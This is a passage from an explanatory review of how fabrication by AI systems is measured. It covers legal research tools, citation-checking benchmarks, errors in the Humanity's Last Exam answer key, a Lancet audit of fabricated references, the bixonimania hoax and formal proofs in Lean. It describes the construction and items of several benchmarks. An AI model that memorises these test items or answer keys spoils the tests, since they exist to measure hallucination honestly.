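*InclusionMed* uses a stricter test, made up of 312 diagnostic cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A reply earns credit only if its main diagnosis is correct and the case supports every other diagnosis it gives. The published score combines failures to find the right diagnosis with failures caused by adding an unsupported one. Counting them separately would show how often a model that found the right diagnosis also added an unsupported one.

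## Legal tests: research tools and citation checking

A lawyer can settle many doubts about a legal answer by opening the statute or opinion it cites. This makes fabrications easier to count in law than in medicine, where graders usually score an answer against a rubric. Some legal tests put questions to a research tool, and others check whether a program can find the wrong citations in a document.

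### Legal research tools in 2024

In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. All three use retrieval. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero".

The researchers preregistered 202 questions, which means they filed the list publicly before running the test and so could not pick out the questions that the tools got wrong:

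- 80 were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam course.
- 70 concerned law that differs between jurisdictions or had recently changed.
- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.
- 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels.

They pasted each question into the tool's chat window by hand. One of three labellers with legal expertise then read the answer and classed it as accurate, incomplete or hallucinated.

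| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 17% | about half |

All three tools did better than GPT-4 without retrieval. Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers rather than cases and statutes, was wrong in about half of its full answers. Its error rate across all questions was almost as low as that of Lexis+ AI only because it left most questions without a full answer.

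These rates also count factual errors and claims that the cited sources don't support, so outright invention was rarer, though Westlaw's tool did quote a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. More often, the tools found real documents and misused them. Magesh and colleagues compared the hallucinated answers with the documents behind them and found that poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, and faulty reasoning to 61% of Westlaw's.

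A specialist can spot some of these mistakes at once. For example, Westlaw's tool stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do. A specialist can find other mistakes only by reading the cited opinion. The tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral has recovered part of the loan money, but the Supreme Court held the opposite. In other answers, the tool relied on a case that a later court had overruled, without citing it. The researchers suspect that the software hides citations to overruled cases, which would remove the information a lawyer most needs to catch the error.

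Part of Westlaw's high hallucination rate may come from the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A longer answer has more chances to contain an error, and a single error is enough for the whole answer to count as hallucinated. Dividing each rate by average answer length gives about 9% per 100 words for Westlaw and 8% for Lexis+ AI. This adjustment is crude, because an answer with five errors counts the same as one with a single error.

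### The vendors' reply

The first version of the study covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI. A company spokesperson told Law360 (*Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*) that this product was not meant for researching cases and statutes, and that Westlaw's tool was the right one for that. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' several requests for access to Westlaw's tool, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024). The researchers tested it in late May 2024, and it hallucinated about twice as often as the other two tools.

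Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests. Two lawyers graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer settled their disagreements. He suggested that the study found a higher error rate because it included types of questions that customers rarely ask.

Dahn did not name these types, but the likeliest candidates are the 52 questions that rested on a false premise or asked for a simple fact. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on about 67 of the 202 questions, so its rate on the other 150 would be 10% only if it had hallucinated on all 52. That is very unlikely, because the tools answered false-premise questions more accurately than any other category. A better explanation may be that customers ask easier questions. Magesh and colleagues made theirs hard on purpose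 and do not present their rate as an estimate for everyday use. Thomson Reuters may also have used a looser standard of accuracy, since Dahn's reply does not define the term.

In the headline of its reply to the Stanford study, LexisNexis says the study found that Lexis+ AI provides accurate responses at more than three times the rate of its rival's product. The company also concedes that no generative AI tool is fully accurate, and it stands only by its narrower claim about linked citations.

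These results describe products from early 2024, so they are a poor basis for choosing one today. Lexis+ AI's answers were changing even during the study. The risk remains, however. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a federal court order from October 2026 about filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. A single case cannot establish the current error rate, but it shows that people still file such answers unchecked.

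### Lawyers and AI on the same questions

Testing these tools is slow, even for a large firm. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) reports that the law firm Paul Weiss spent nearly a year and a half testing one product without producing hard metrics, because checking the answers took so much effort. Paul Weiss and several other firms later wrote questions for a shared test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025).

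The firms supplied 200 questions typical of private practice. For each, they wrote an ideal answer and listed the signs of a correct response, including the sources it should cite. In July 2025, Vals AI put the questions to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Lawyers at a US firm answered the same questions over two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI.

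Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who or what had written them. At least two people scored each answer, and a third checked every score of zero. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%. Overall, the AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%. ChatGPT matched the specialist tools on accuracy, at 80%, but scored 6 points lower on sources.

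None of these figures is a fabrication rate, and a tool could invent sources now and then and still have a respectable average. For example, an answer that states the law correctly and clearly but rests entirely on an invented case could get full marks for accuracy and presentation and none for sources, for a total of 0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 60%.

The lawyers received fewer zeros than the AI products, so their lower score does not mean that they made more mistakes. They lost points because their short answers often left out something the reference answer required. Physicians lost points on HealthBench Professional in much the same way.

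One comparison in the Vals AI report exaggerates how far the lawyers trailed AI. Vals AI found that AI beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of 9 points where they did better. These figures imply that AI led by an average of at least 0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points across all questions, but its overall lead was only 5 to 9 points. The question-by-question comparison may have used the best of the four AI answers to each question, but a lawyer who chose one product would get only that product's answers.

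The test was also simpler than real research. Each tool received a single prompt specifying the jurisdiction to search, with no follow-up questions. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

### Whether newer models invent fewer citations

Liu and colleagues tested eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. Each had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They collected court filings with fabricated citations, used them to write prompts that would produce similar documents, and gave the same 92 prompts to every model. They then looked up more than 8,000 citations in CourtListener and Westlaw.

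The fabrication rate fell from around 25% for GPT-3.5 to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001). At the lowest rate, a document with 20 citations would contain 0.25 fabrications on average, compared with 1.3 at GPT-5.1's rate.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and the cases are less well known. The median case GPT-3.5 cited had over 500 citations elsewhere, compared with 105 for one version of GPT-4o. Obscure cases are harder to check and perhaps harder for a model to remember. But obscurity can't fully explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and had the lowest fabrication rate.

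The prompts came from filings that had already gone wrong, so ordinary legal drafting may produce fewer fabrications. The total error rate could still be higher, because the count leaves out support errors. The trend is good evidence that progress has been uneven, but it covers only one company's models and stops in late 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models lawyers use now.

### Building a test for citation checkers

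If models keep inventing citations, a program that catches them would be valuable. Liu and colleagues built a test for such programs, called LePhantomCite, with 1,300 entries. The first 1,000 are excerpts from appellate briefs that predate ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of these:

- For a nonexistent citation, they combined a made-up series of law reports with random volume and page numbers.
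- For a mismatched name, they swapped in the name or reference of another real case.
- For a wrong page, they chose a number between the first page of the decision and the correct page.
- For a misquotation or a misrepresented holding, they had a language model alter the wording.

When they changed a case's name or reference, they changed it throughout the brief, so that a checker could not find the error by comparing two mentions of the same case.

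The other 300 entries are statements by language models about what real cases decided. The researchers checked them all against Westlaw and found only 42 correct. These entries matter because the models made the errors unprompted, and it is difficult to alter a holding convincingly.

One kind of planted error, the nonexistent citation, is probably too easy to detect. One example is "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183", but the California Reporter has no fourth series, so a checker that recognises the names of law reports could reject it without searching for the case. When a model invents a case in a real brief, it can just as easily cite a real series.

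### How the checker works

The checker is a language model with access to search tools. It keeps a written record of every citation, quotation and legal claim in the excerpt, and marks each one as correct, hallucinated or pending. It then works through them in steps:

1. Look up the citation in CourtListener.
2. If the case is there, fetch the opinion and search it for the quotation or holding.
3. If it is not there, search CourtListener by keyword or search the web.
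4. Update the record after every action and choose the next one.
5. Stop when everything has a verdict or after 30 steps, and list the passages that appear to be wrong.

This order is typical but not fixed, because the model chooses it. In one excerpt, GPT-5 could not find *Walters v. Benedict College*, a real but unpublished decision, in CourtListener. It then searched the web, found a court document that cited the case, and correctly marked the citation as genuine.

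Liu and colleagues ran the checker with five models on 390 entries. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made agent, with the newer model Opus 4.8 and the same legal database. The lower half of the table shows what the results would mean for every 100 errors in the test.

| | GPT-5 without search | GPT-5 with search | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 36.9% | 40.8% | 76.1% |
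| Recall | 58.2% | 84.4% | 62.8% |
| F1 | 45.2% | 55.0% | 68.8% |
| Errors found | 58 | 84 | 63 |
| Errors missed | 42 | 16 | 37 |
| False alarms | 100 | 123 | 20 |

Search helped GPT-5 find many more errors, but about three in five of its flags were still false alarms. About three in four of Claude Code's flags were correct, but it missed more than twice as many errors as GPT-5 with search. The two checkers differ in both model and software, so it is unclear which difference made Claude Code more cautious.

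GPT-5's recall depended heavily on the type of error:

| Error type | GPT-5 with search | Gemini 2.5 Flash with search |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 100% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% |
| Wrong page reference | 52.8% | 18.9% |

Both models caught every error that a lookup can reveal, but their results differed on errors that required reading the opinion. Page references were the hardest to check, largely because about a fifth of the opinions the checkers retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text.

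More than a third of GPT-5's misses happened because it ran out of steps, often after repeating a search that had already failed. It averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or four to five per citation. At that pace, the longest brief in the collection, which has more than 1,000 citations, would take over 4,000 steps.

### What a law clerk would see

About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. Real briefs contain a smaller share of errors, so false alarms would make up more of a checker's flags. Suppose a clerk checks a brief with 100 citations, of which 7 are wrong, close to GPT-5.1's rate. If each checker finds errors and raises false alarms at the same rates as in the test, GPT-5 would flag about 43 citations, 6 of them correctly. Claude Code would flag about 10, 4 of them correctly.

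If each citation takes five minutes to check, GPT-5's list of flagged citations would take about three and a half hours, Claude Code's about 50 minutes, and all 100 citations more than eight hours. GPT-5 would miss about one error in the brief and Claude Code about three. For a court, the longer list is probably worth the extra hours, because a missed fabrication could end up in a judgment.

Better access to legal databases would remove some of the false alarms. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. Claude Code often found the case by searching for its content, which avoids a false alarm but leaves the reference number unchecked.

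Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were correct. When Liu and colleagues reviewed its flags, they found more than ten mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the original briefs, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. They corrected the reference labels before calculating the scores. The model had found errors that the people who prepared the data did not know about, as also happened with the medical labels that Cecil and Freedman re-examined.

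### Checking a claim against the full opinion

Checking a claim is easier when the checker is given the right document. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, tested this with PARCEL, a set of 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court. The claims are modeled on the short notes that lawyers put in brackets after a citation, such as "(holding that the crime of making a terroristic threat is a bail-qualifying offense)".

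The researchers collected more than 700 such notes from real briefs and kept 180 as examples. A language model then wrote 849 accurate claims about 85 recent decisions and altered them to produce two kinds of error. About half of the claims in the final set contradict the decision, for instance by reversing the outcome or attributing a dissent to the majority. Another quarter add something plausible that the decision does not contain, such as a precedent the court never cited.

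Seven models received each claim with the full opinion and classified the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. Gemini 3 Flash was the most accurate, at 0.97, and Llama 3.3 70B the least, at 0.81. These scores are much higher than those on LePhantomCite, but here the models did not have to find the opinion or match claims to citations.

On average, models accepted as supported only 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4% of the claims it did not address. Much of the second figure is due to Llama, which accepted 48.8% of the unaddressed claims. Without Llama, the average is 9.9%, and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.7%. A hurried lawyer is also likely to miss this kind of error, because nothing in the opinion contradicts the claim.

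There are two reasons to be cautious about the results. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the example notes and appears to have also written the claims, which may have given it an advantage. The labels also come from the instructions for writing each claim, and Demir and Canbaz do not say that lawyers reviewed the finished set.

One of their examples shows why a review would help. A claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion did not use those words, but it cited the section of New York traffic law that defines the offence. The claim was labelled unsupported, and at least six of the seven models failed to give that answer. Demir and Canbaz conclude that the models relied on their general legal knowledge instead of the text. But many lawyers would accept the description as accurate, since the opinion cites the statute. Whether this is a support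 error depends on how much legal knowledge a reader may use to interpret the opinion, and a practising lawyer is better placed to decide that than the model that wrote the claim.

The models often made different mistakes. On 290 claims, at least three of the seven models were wrong, but all seven were wrong on only 8. Comparing several models' answers could therefore catch many of the errors that one model would miss.

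### When the right authority is missing

A research tool sometimes searches a set of cases that lacks the right one. It should then report that it found no match, but it may return the closest case instead. Demir tested this in October 2026 with CaseHOLD, an existing set of 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model must pick which of five holdings the court attributed to that case. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and in 1,670 items replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

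He compared six ordinary language models with four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows five of the ten.

| Model | Type | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right one was there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1% | 2.6% |
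| pplx-decider | Decision model | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| Jev | Decision model | 30.1% | 26.2% |

The six language models picked a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of the items that had no right one. Jev did this least often, but it also rejected the correct holding about a quarter of the time. Accuracy alone would not show this difference, which is Kalai and colleagues' objection to most benchmarks.

These rates probably overstate the problem for the best current systems. Demir used mostly small, cheap models at their lowest reasoning setting and gave them no way to look up the cited case. Some items may also be hard for a lawyer, because a short passage does not always contain enough information to rule out the substitute holding.

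The more useful result concerns pairs of models. On a held-out 70% of the items, Gemini 3.8 Flash alone gave a wrong citation 18.4% of the time. Demir then accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, and sent the rest to a person. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%, while the share of items that needed review even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. If a wrong citation is *k* times as costly as an unnecessary review, the pair is better when

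9.4*k* + 12.7 < 18.4*k* + 3.0,

which means when *k* is above about 1.1. A wrong citation can lead to court sanctions and an unnecessary review costs a lawyer a few minutes, so almost any firm should prefer the pair. The second model added only about 1% to the cost.

Many firms cannot send client documents to an outside service, so Demir also trained Qwen3-8B, a small model that runs on a single workstation. Training it to imitate Jev's probabilities gave it an accuracy of 63.8%, almost identical to Jev's. Training it on the correct answers instead raised accuracy to 74.9%, but that version picked a holding in 38.1% of the items where none was right, compared with 31.2% for the version that imitated Jev.

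## Scientific tests: expert questions, references and proofs

Scientific answers can be harder to check than legal ones because they may depend on dozens of papers that disagree or on a long chain of calculations. Scientists have exposed fabrication by asking models questions that specialists can answer, looking up references in bulk and, in mathematics, having a program check a proof line by line.

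### Questions that specialists write

For *ExpertQA* (2023), Malaviya, Lee and colleagues asked 484 people with expertise in 32 fields to write questions from their own areas. They then judged AI systems' answers to their own questions, including whether the claims were true and whether the sources supported them, and corrected what was wrong. This produced 2,177 questions with checked answers. Someone who wrote a question knows what a good answer has to contain, which an outside grader may not. But a single expert's judgment doesn't show where other experts would disagree, and the systems in the study are now far out of date.

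Asai, He and colleagues (2024) tested *OpenScholar*, a system that answers questions from the scientific literature. It searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer with citations, generates feedback on the draft, and revises it. The test had 2,967 questions written by specialists in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine, and 208 long answers. GPT-4o without this search system fabricated citations 78 to 90% of the time, while OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts.

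When experts compared the systems' answers with those other experts had written, they preferred the answers from OpenScholar running on GPT-4o 70% of the time, and those from GPT-4o alone 32% of the time. Such preferences are weak evidence about fabrication, because a reader may choose the fuller answer without noticing a false claim in it. Cecil and Freedman's labellers gave top ratings to many answers with faulty sections.

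Some newer tests penalise wrong answers but not abstentions, as Kalai and colleagues recommend. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs one such test, AA-Omniscience, which has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

When a test penalizes wrong answers, mistakes in the answer key distort scores more. If a fifth of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would be scored as 80% accurate. If each answer marked wrong also lost the model a point, its net score would be 80 − 20 = 60 out of 100, a misleading sign of a fabrication problem that the model does not have. For the current version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis revised questions that were ambiguous or had errors.

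### Errors in the answer key

The best-documented case of a faulty key is Humanity's Last Exam, which the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI launched in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, written by over 1,000 specialists. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), the organisers gave each submitted question to several AI models and rejected it if the models answered correctly. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong, which then went to expert reviewers.

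This filter makes the exam hard, but it also concentrates mistakes. If the official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the question passes the filter. Suppose 3% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong official answer and all 2,100 of them passed. They would make up 16% of the 13,000 questions that reached the reviewers. The reviewers were unlikely to remove them all. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

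In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its agent looked for evidence on each official answer, and independent specialists took part in the evaluation. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The verdict on the other 20% depended on how one read the question.

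One question was which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, each lasting less than a thousandth of a second. Chemists predict that oganesson would be a solid at room temperature and more reactive than the other members of its group, so "radon" is a defensible answer, but a model that gave it would be marked wrong.

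An answer that conflicts with the literature may still be right, since papers contain mistakes. FutureHouse also had an interest in showing what its agent could do. Scale AI later revised the paper describing the exam and reported its own check, in which experts disputed 18% of the answers in a health-focused subset. Under a method closer to FutureHouse's, the figure rose to 25%. Much of the gap between the two organisations' figures therefore seems to come from how they counted disagreement.

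If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a specialist who makes no mistakes would score about 82%, or 71% if 29% are wrong. Both scores are below the 90% or so that Live Science reports human experts achieve in their own fields. That figure can't be right for these questions unless the experts make the same mistakes as the key or the audits overstate the key's errors.

FutureHouse released a smaller set of chemistry and biology questions that it had vetted. The exam's makers went further and created HLE-Diamond by cleaning and refining the original questions with input from research communities. It has 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, and 272 of them include an image. A model may score higher on the new set simply because fewer correct answers are marked wrong. Artificial Analysis gives a different reason for not comparing its HLE-Diamond scores directly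 with its scores on the older exam, which is that the two use different questions.

HLE-Diamond also does not measure fabrication in the explanations models give for correct answers. The prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence score, but a model judge awards the point if the answer matches the key. A model can therefore support the right answer with an invented experiment and still get full marks. A specialist would have to read the explanation to catch the fabrication.

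### Looking up 97 million references

References are easier to check in bulk because a program can search for each one. In May 2026, *The Lancet* published a letter by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who had searched for invented references in biomedical papers. The papers came from the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive, and appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. HealthDay reports that the search covered 2,471,758 papers and 125,615,773 references.

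The program compared what each reference claimed with what the databases held. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Keep the references that carry a PubMed identifier, a number that points to one record in the database. This left 97.1 million.
2. Retrieve the record for that number from PubMed and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications.
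3. Compare the record with the details in the citing paper, using a score for how similar the texts are, and flag mismatches.
4. Pass the flagged references through a series of filters to remove false alarms.
5. Search for the remaining ones in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar.

If none of the four databases had the paper, the researchers classed the reference as fabricated. If the paper existed but the identifier belonged to another paper, they recorded an ordinary reference error. They used AI to distinguish fabricated references from differences in formatting, such as a shortened title, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

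They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate was stable through 2023 and rose sharply from the middle of 2024:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference | Same, per 10,000 papers | Fabricated references per 10,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 | 3.5 | about 4 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 | 21.8 | 51.3 (end of year) |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 | 36.1 | 56.9 |

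The last two columns are easy to confuse. The business magazine Raconteur reported that 56.9 of every 10,000 papers contain fabricated references, but the correct figure is one in 277, or about 36 in 10,000. The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers is 56.9, which is higher because some papers have several, as the chart in Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) shows. The widely quoted 12-fold rise is also in references, while the share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

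### How far to trust the count

The program's precision was 91%, so about 364 of the 4,046 references it flagged may be false alarms. These probably make the rise look smaller than it was. If they are spread evenly over the papers, they add about 1.5 per 10,000 to the rate in every period. Without them, the rate would have risen from about 2.5 in 2023 to 55.4 in the latest period, roughly 22-fold, instead of from 4 to 56.9. The exact multiple is uncertain because the starting rate is so small, but false alarms alone can't explain the trend.

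Missed fabrications are a bigger problem. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers estimated precision but not recall. They also excluded the 23% of references without a PubMed identifier, which may include many fabrications. A nonexistent paper has no PubMed record, so the audit could detect it only if the reference gave another paper's identifier. Many of the excluded references will be genuine books, websites and articles in journals that PubMed does not cover, but the true number of fabrications is probably well above 4,046.

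Raconteur mentions another study, which found that 2% of all citations in papers on the Social Science Research Network, a site where researchers post drafts, were hallucinated. The latest rate in the *Lancet* audit works out to about one in 7,000 references checked, assuming that the average number of references per paper is the same throughout. Social science drafts may well be worse than published biomedical papers, but a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that the two studies also counted differently.

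The audit cannot show who or what invented the references. According to CIDRAP, the explanations Topaz and colleagues consider are careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which sell fraudulent or poor-quality manuscripts. The timing is consistent with AI use, since chatbots became widely available in late 2022 and 2023 and papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. More paper-mill activity or changes in which journals the archive covers could also have contributed. The audit found 15 fabricated references in 11 papers that appeared in a single surgical journal and had the same two core authors. Those references covered subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut bacteria.

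Models fabricate enough references to account for the number found in published papers. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier estimates that 30 to 69% of model-generated biomedical references are fabricated. Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025), in *AI in conjunctivitis research*, searched for the titles of references on eye infections and classed only 13% of ChatGPT's and 7% of DeepSeek's as fake or inaccurate. Published papers have far lower rates, so either few authors take references from chatbots or most who do remove the fakes first.

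A specialist may not notice a fabricated reference. In a 2025 paper on a technique for rerouting urine after surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Each fake fitted the narrow topic, listed real urologists as authors and had a plausible date. Searching a database is a better way to check such references than relying on a urologist's memory.

Specialists are more useful after the search. The letter calls on publishers to correct or retract papers whose conclusions depend on fabricated references, and someone who knows the subject has to identify those papers. According to Columbia Nursing, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, which leaves about 45 on which they had acted. Other papers already cite some of the invented references, and some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care.

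Like any simple lookup, the program also misses support errors. Topaz and colleagues cite reviews that found some kind of error in about a quarter of references in medical journals. The audit would miss most of those errors because the cited papers exist.

### A fake disease with real papers

A reference can exist and support the claim but still be worthless. In 2024, a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called bixonimania, in which too much blue light from screens supposedly makes the eyes sore and darkens the skin around them. The team described it in a blog post and then in two papers on a preprint server, a site that publishes research before peer review.

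The researchers made the hoax easy to detect. The invented condition's name ended in "-mania", which doctors use for psychiatric conditions, not for skin around the eyes. The lead author's listed affiliation was a nonexistent university in a nonexistent Californian city. One paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and credited its funding to a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a character in *The Simpsons*.

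Chatbots nevertheless presented bixonimania as a real disease. Microsoft Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that blue light causes it. Some chatbots suggested it to users who described only the symptoms. After *Nature* reported the experiment in April 2026, several systems began to give corrected answers.

These chatbots made factual errors, but they did not fabricate the disease, because their source supported what they wrote. In PhantomBench, by contrast, Jung and Gonen asked models about names that do not appear in a huge collection of text. A citation checker would have passed bixonimania, because the preprint can be found and describes the disease. Only someone who judged the quality of the source would have rejected it.

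A dermatologist who opened the preprint would have recognized it as fake within minutes, but people do not always open what they cite. A paper on dark circles around the eyes in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of the fake preprints, and the journal retracted it in March 2026. Neither its authors nor its reviewers had caught the problem before publication. The experiment does not measure an error rate, and this disease is no longer much use as a test, because chatbots can now find articles about the hoax.

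### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematicians can avoid the problem of unreliable sources by having a program check the argument itself. Lean, a widely used proof checker, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. The work has four parts:

1. Someone translates the definitions and the claim into Lean's formal language.
2. A person or a model writes the proof in the same language.
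3. Lean checks every step.
4. A specialist reads the definitions and the claim, and confirms that they mean what mathematicians intended.

The third step catches both kinds of citation error that trouble lawyers. If a model relies on a theorem that is not in Lean's library, Lean reports that the name is unknown. If the theorem is real but does not justify the step, Lean rejects the step. An author can mark a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", which Lean accepts with a warning, so readers should have Lean list the assumptions the finished theorem depends on.

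Lean does not check whether the formal claim matches the one people meant to prove. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the translator omits "greater than 2", the claim is false, because 2 is not the sum of two primes. A model could disprove this version in a few lines and Lean would accept the disproof, but it would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. Lean's own conventions can also mislead a translator. For example, its default whole numbers don't include negatives, so 3 − 5 equals 0 unless the translator chooses a type that does.

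Work on the Navier–Stokes equations in late 2026 shows why the fourth step needs a specialist. These equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that a smooth flow can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, as Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). The official wording of the problem allows such a force. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of breakdown with no outside force, which also has a version that a computer can check. The mathematician Terence Tao describes their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

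Both results fit the headline "Navier–Stokes solutions can blow up", but they are different theorems. To tell them apart, a specialist has to check whether the formal statement requires the force to be zero. The specialist also has to check that the fluid's viscosity is positive, because with zero viscosity the equations become the Euler equations, which are a separate problem. The starting flow must be smooth and meet the problem's conditions far from the centre, and the definition of a breakdown must match the one mathematicians use. Lean would accept a valid proof of any of these variants.

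A proof checker makes a model's unreliability less harmful. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The best five were right 96 to 98% of the time on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% on a stricter measure that required consistent success on related versions of a task. In formal mathematics, a model can fail a thousand times and still contribute a sound proof because the proof checker Lean rejects the failures, but a patient who asks a chatbot one question has no such check on the answer.

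The guarantee covers only the formal theorem. A paper that accompanies a checked proof may still credit an idea to the wrong person or cite an article that does not exist. Lean also cannot establish that a drug works or that a chemical reaction gives the stated product, because those claims depend on evidence outside mathematics.

### What the methods catch and what they cost

| Method | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | What specialists do |
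|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions with a fixed key | Wrong final answers | Inventions in the explanation, and mistakes in the key | Write and check every question |
| Bulk reference lookup | References that do not exist | Support errors and worthless sources | Judge whether a paper survives without its fake references |
| Formal proof | Invalid steps and invented theorems | A formal claim that differs from the intended one | Read the definitions and the claim |

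Expert questions take the most specialist time per item. If checking one answer properly takes half an hour, the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam would take 1,250 hours, and a second opinion on each would double that. But the work can be reused for every new model as long as the questions remain difficult and models have not learned the answers from published copies.

Automation greatly reduces the work of checking references. At five minutes each, people would need about eight million hours to look up the 97.1 million references in the *Lancet* audit. Checking only the 4,046 that the program classed as fabricated would take about 340 hours, and a librarian could do most of it. Checking whether the remaining references support the claims that cite them would take far longer than looking them up, so a journal would have to prioritize the most important ones, such as those behind a treatment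 recommendation.

Formal proof requires the least checking relative to the argument's length, because the specialist can skip the proof and read only the statement and the definitions behind it. That reading still takes expertise, and translating a new area of mathematics into Lean can be a large project. The effort is easier to justify for a theorem that others will build on than for a routine result.

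## Using expert knowledge to make models fabricate less

Finding fabrications does not by itself make a model produce fewer. Specialists can help reduce fabrications by choosing the texts a model answers from or by supplying the judgments that developers use to train it.

### Giving the model the relevant law

The written part of Japan's bar exam presents a long story and asks for a legal argument. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave three models 21 questions from the exam under three conditions: the question alone, the question with sample answers from earlier exams, and the question with both the sample answers and the text of the relevant statutes, which a legally trained team member had picked out by hand. A law school graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the 189 answers.

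The table shows how many of these references were false.

| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% (236 of 681) | 30.8% (177 of 574) | 22.8% (126 of 552) |
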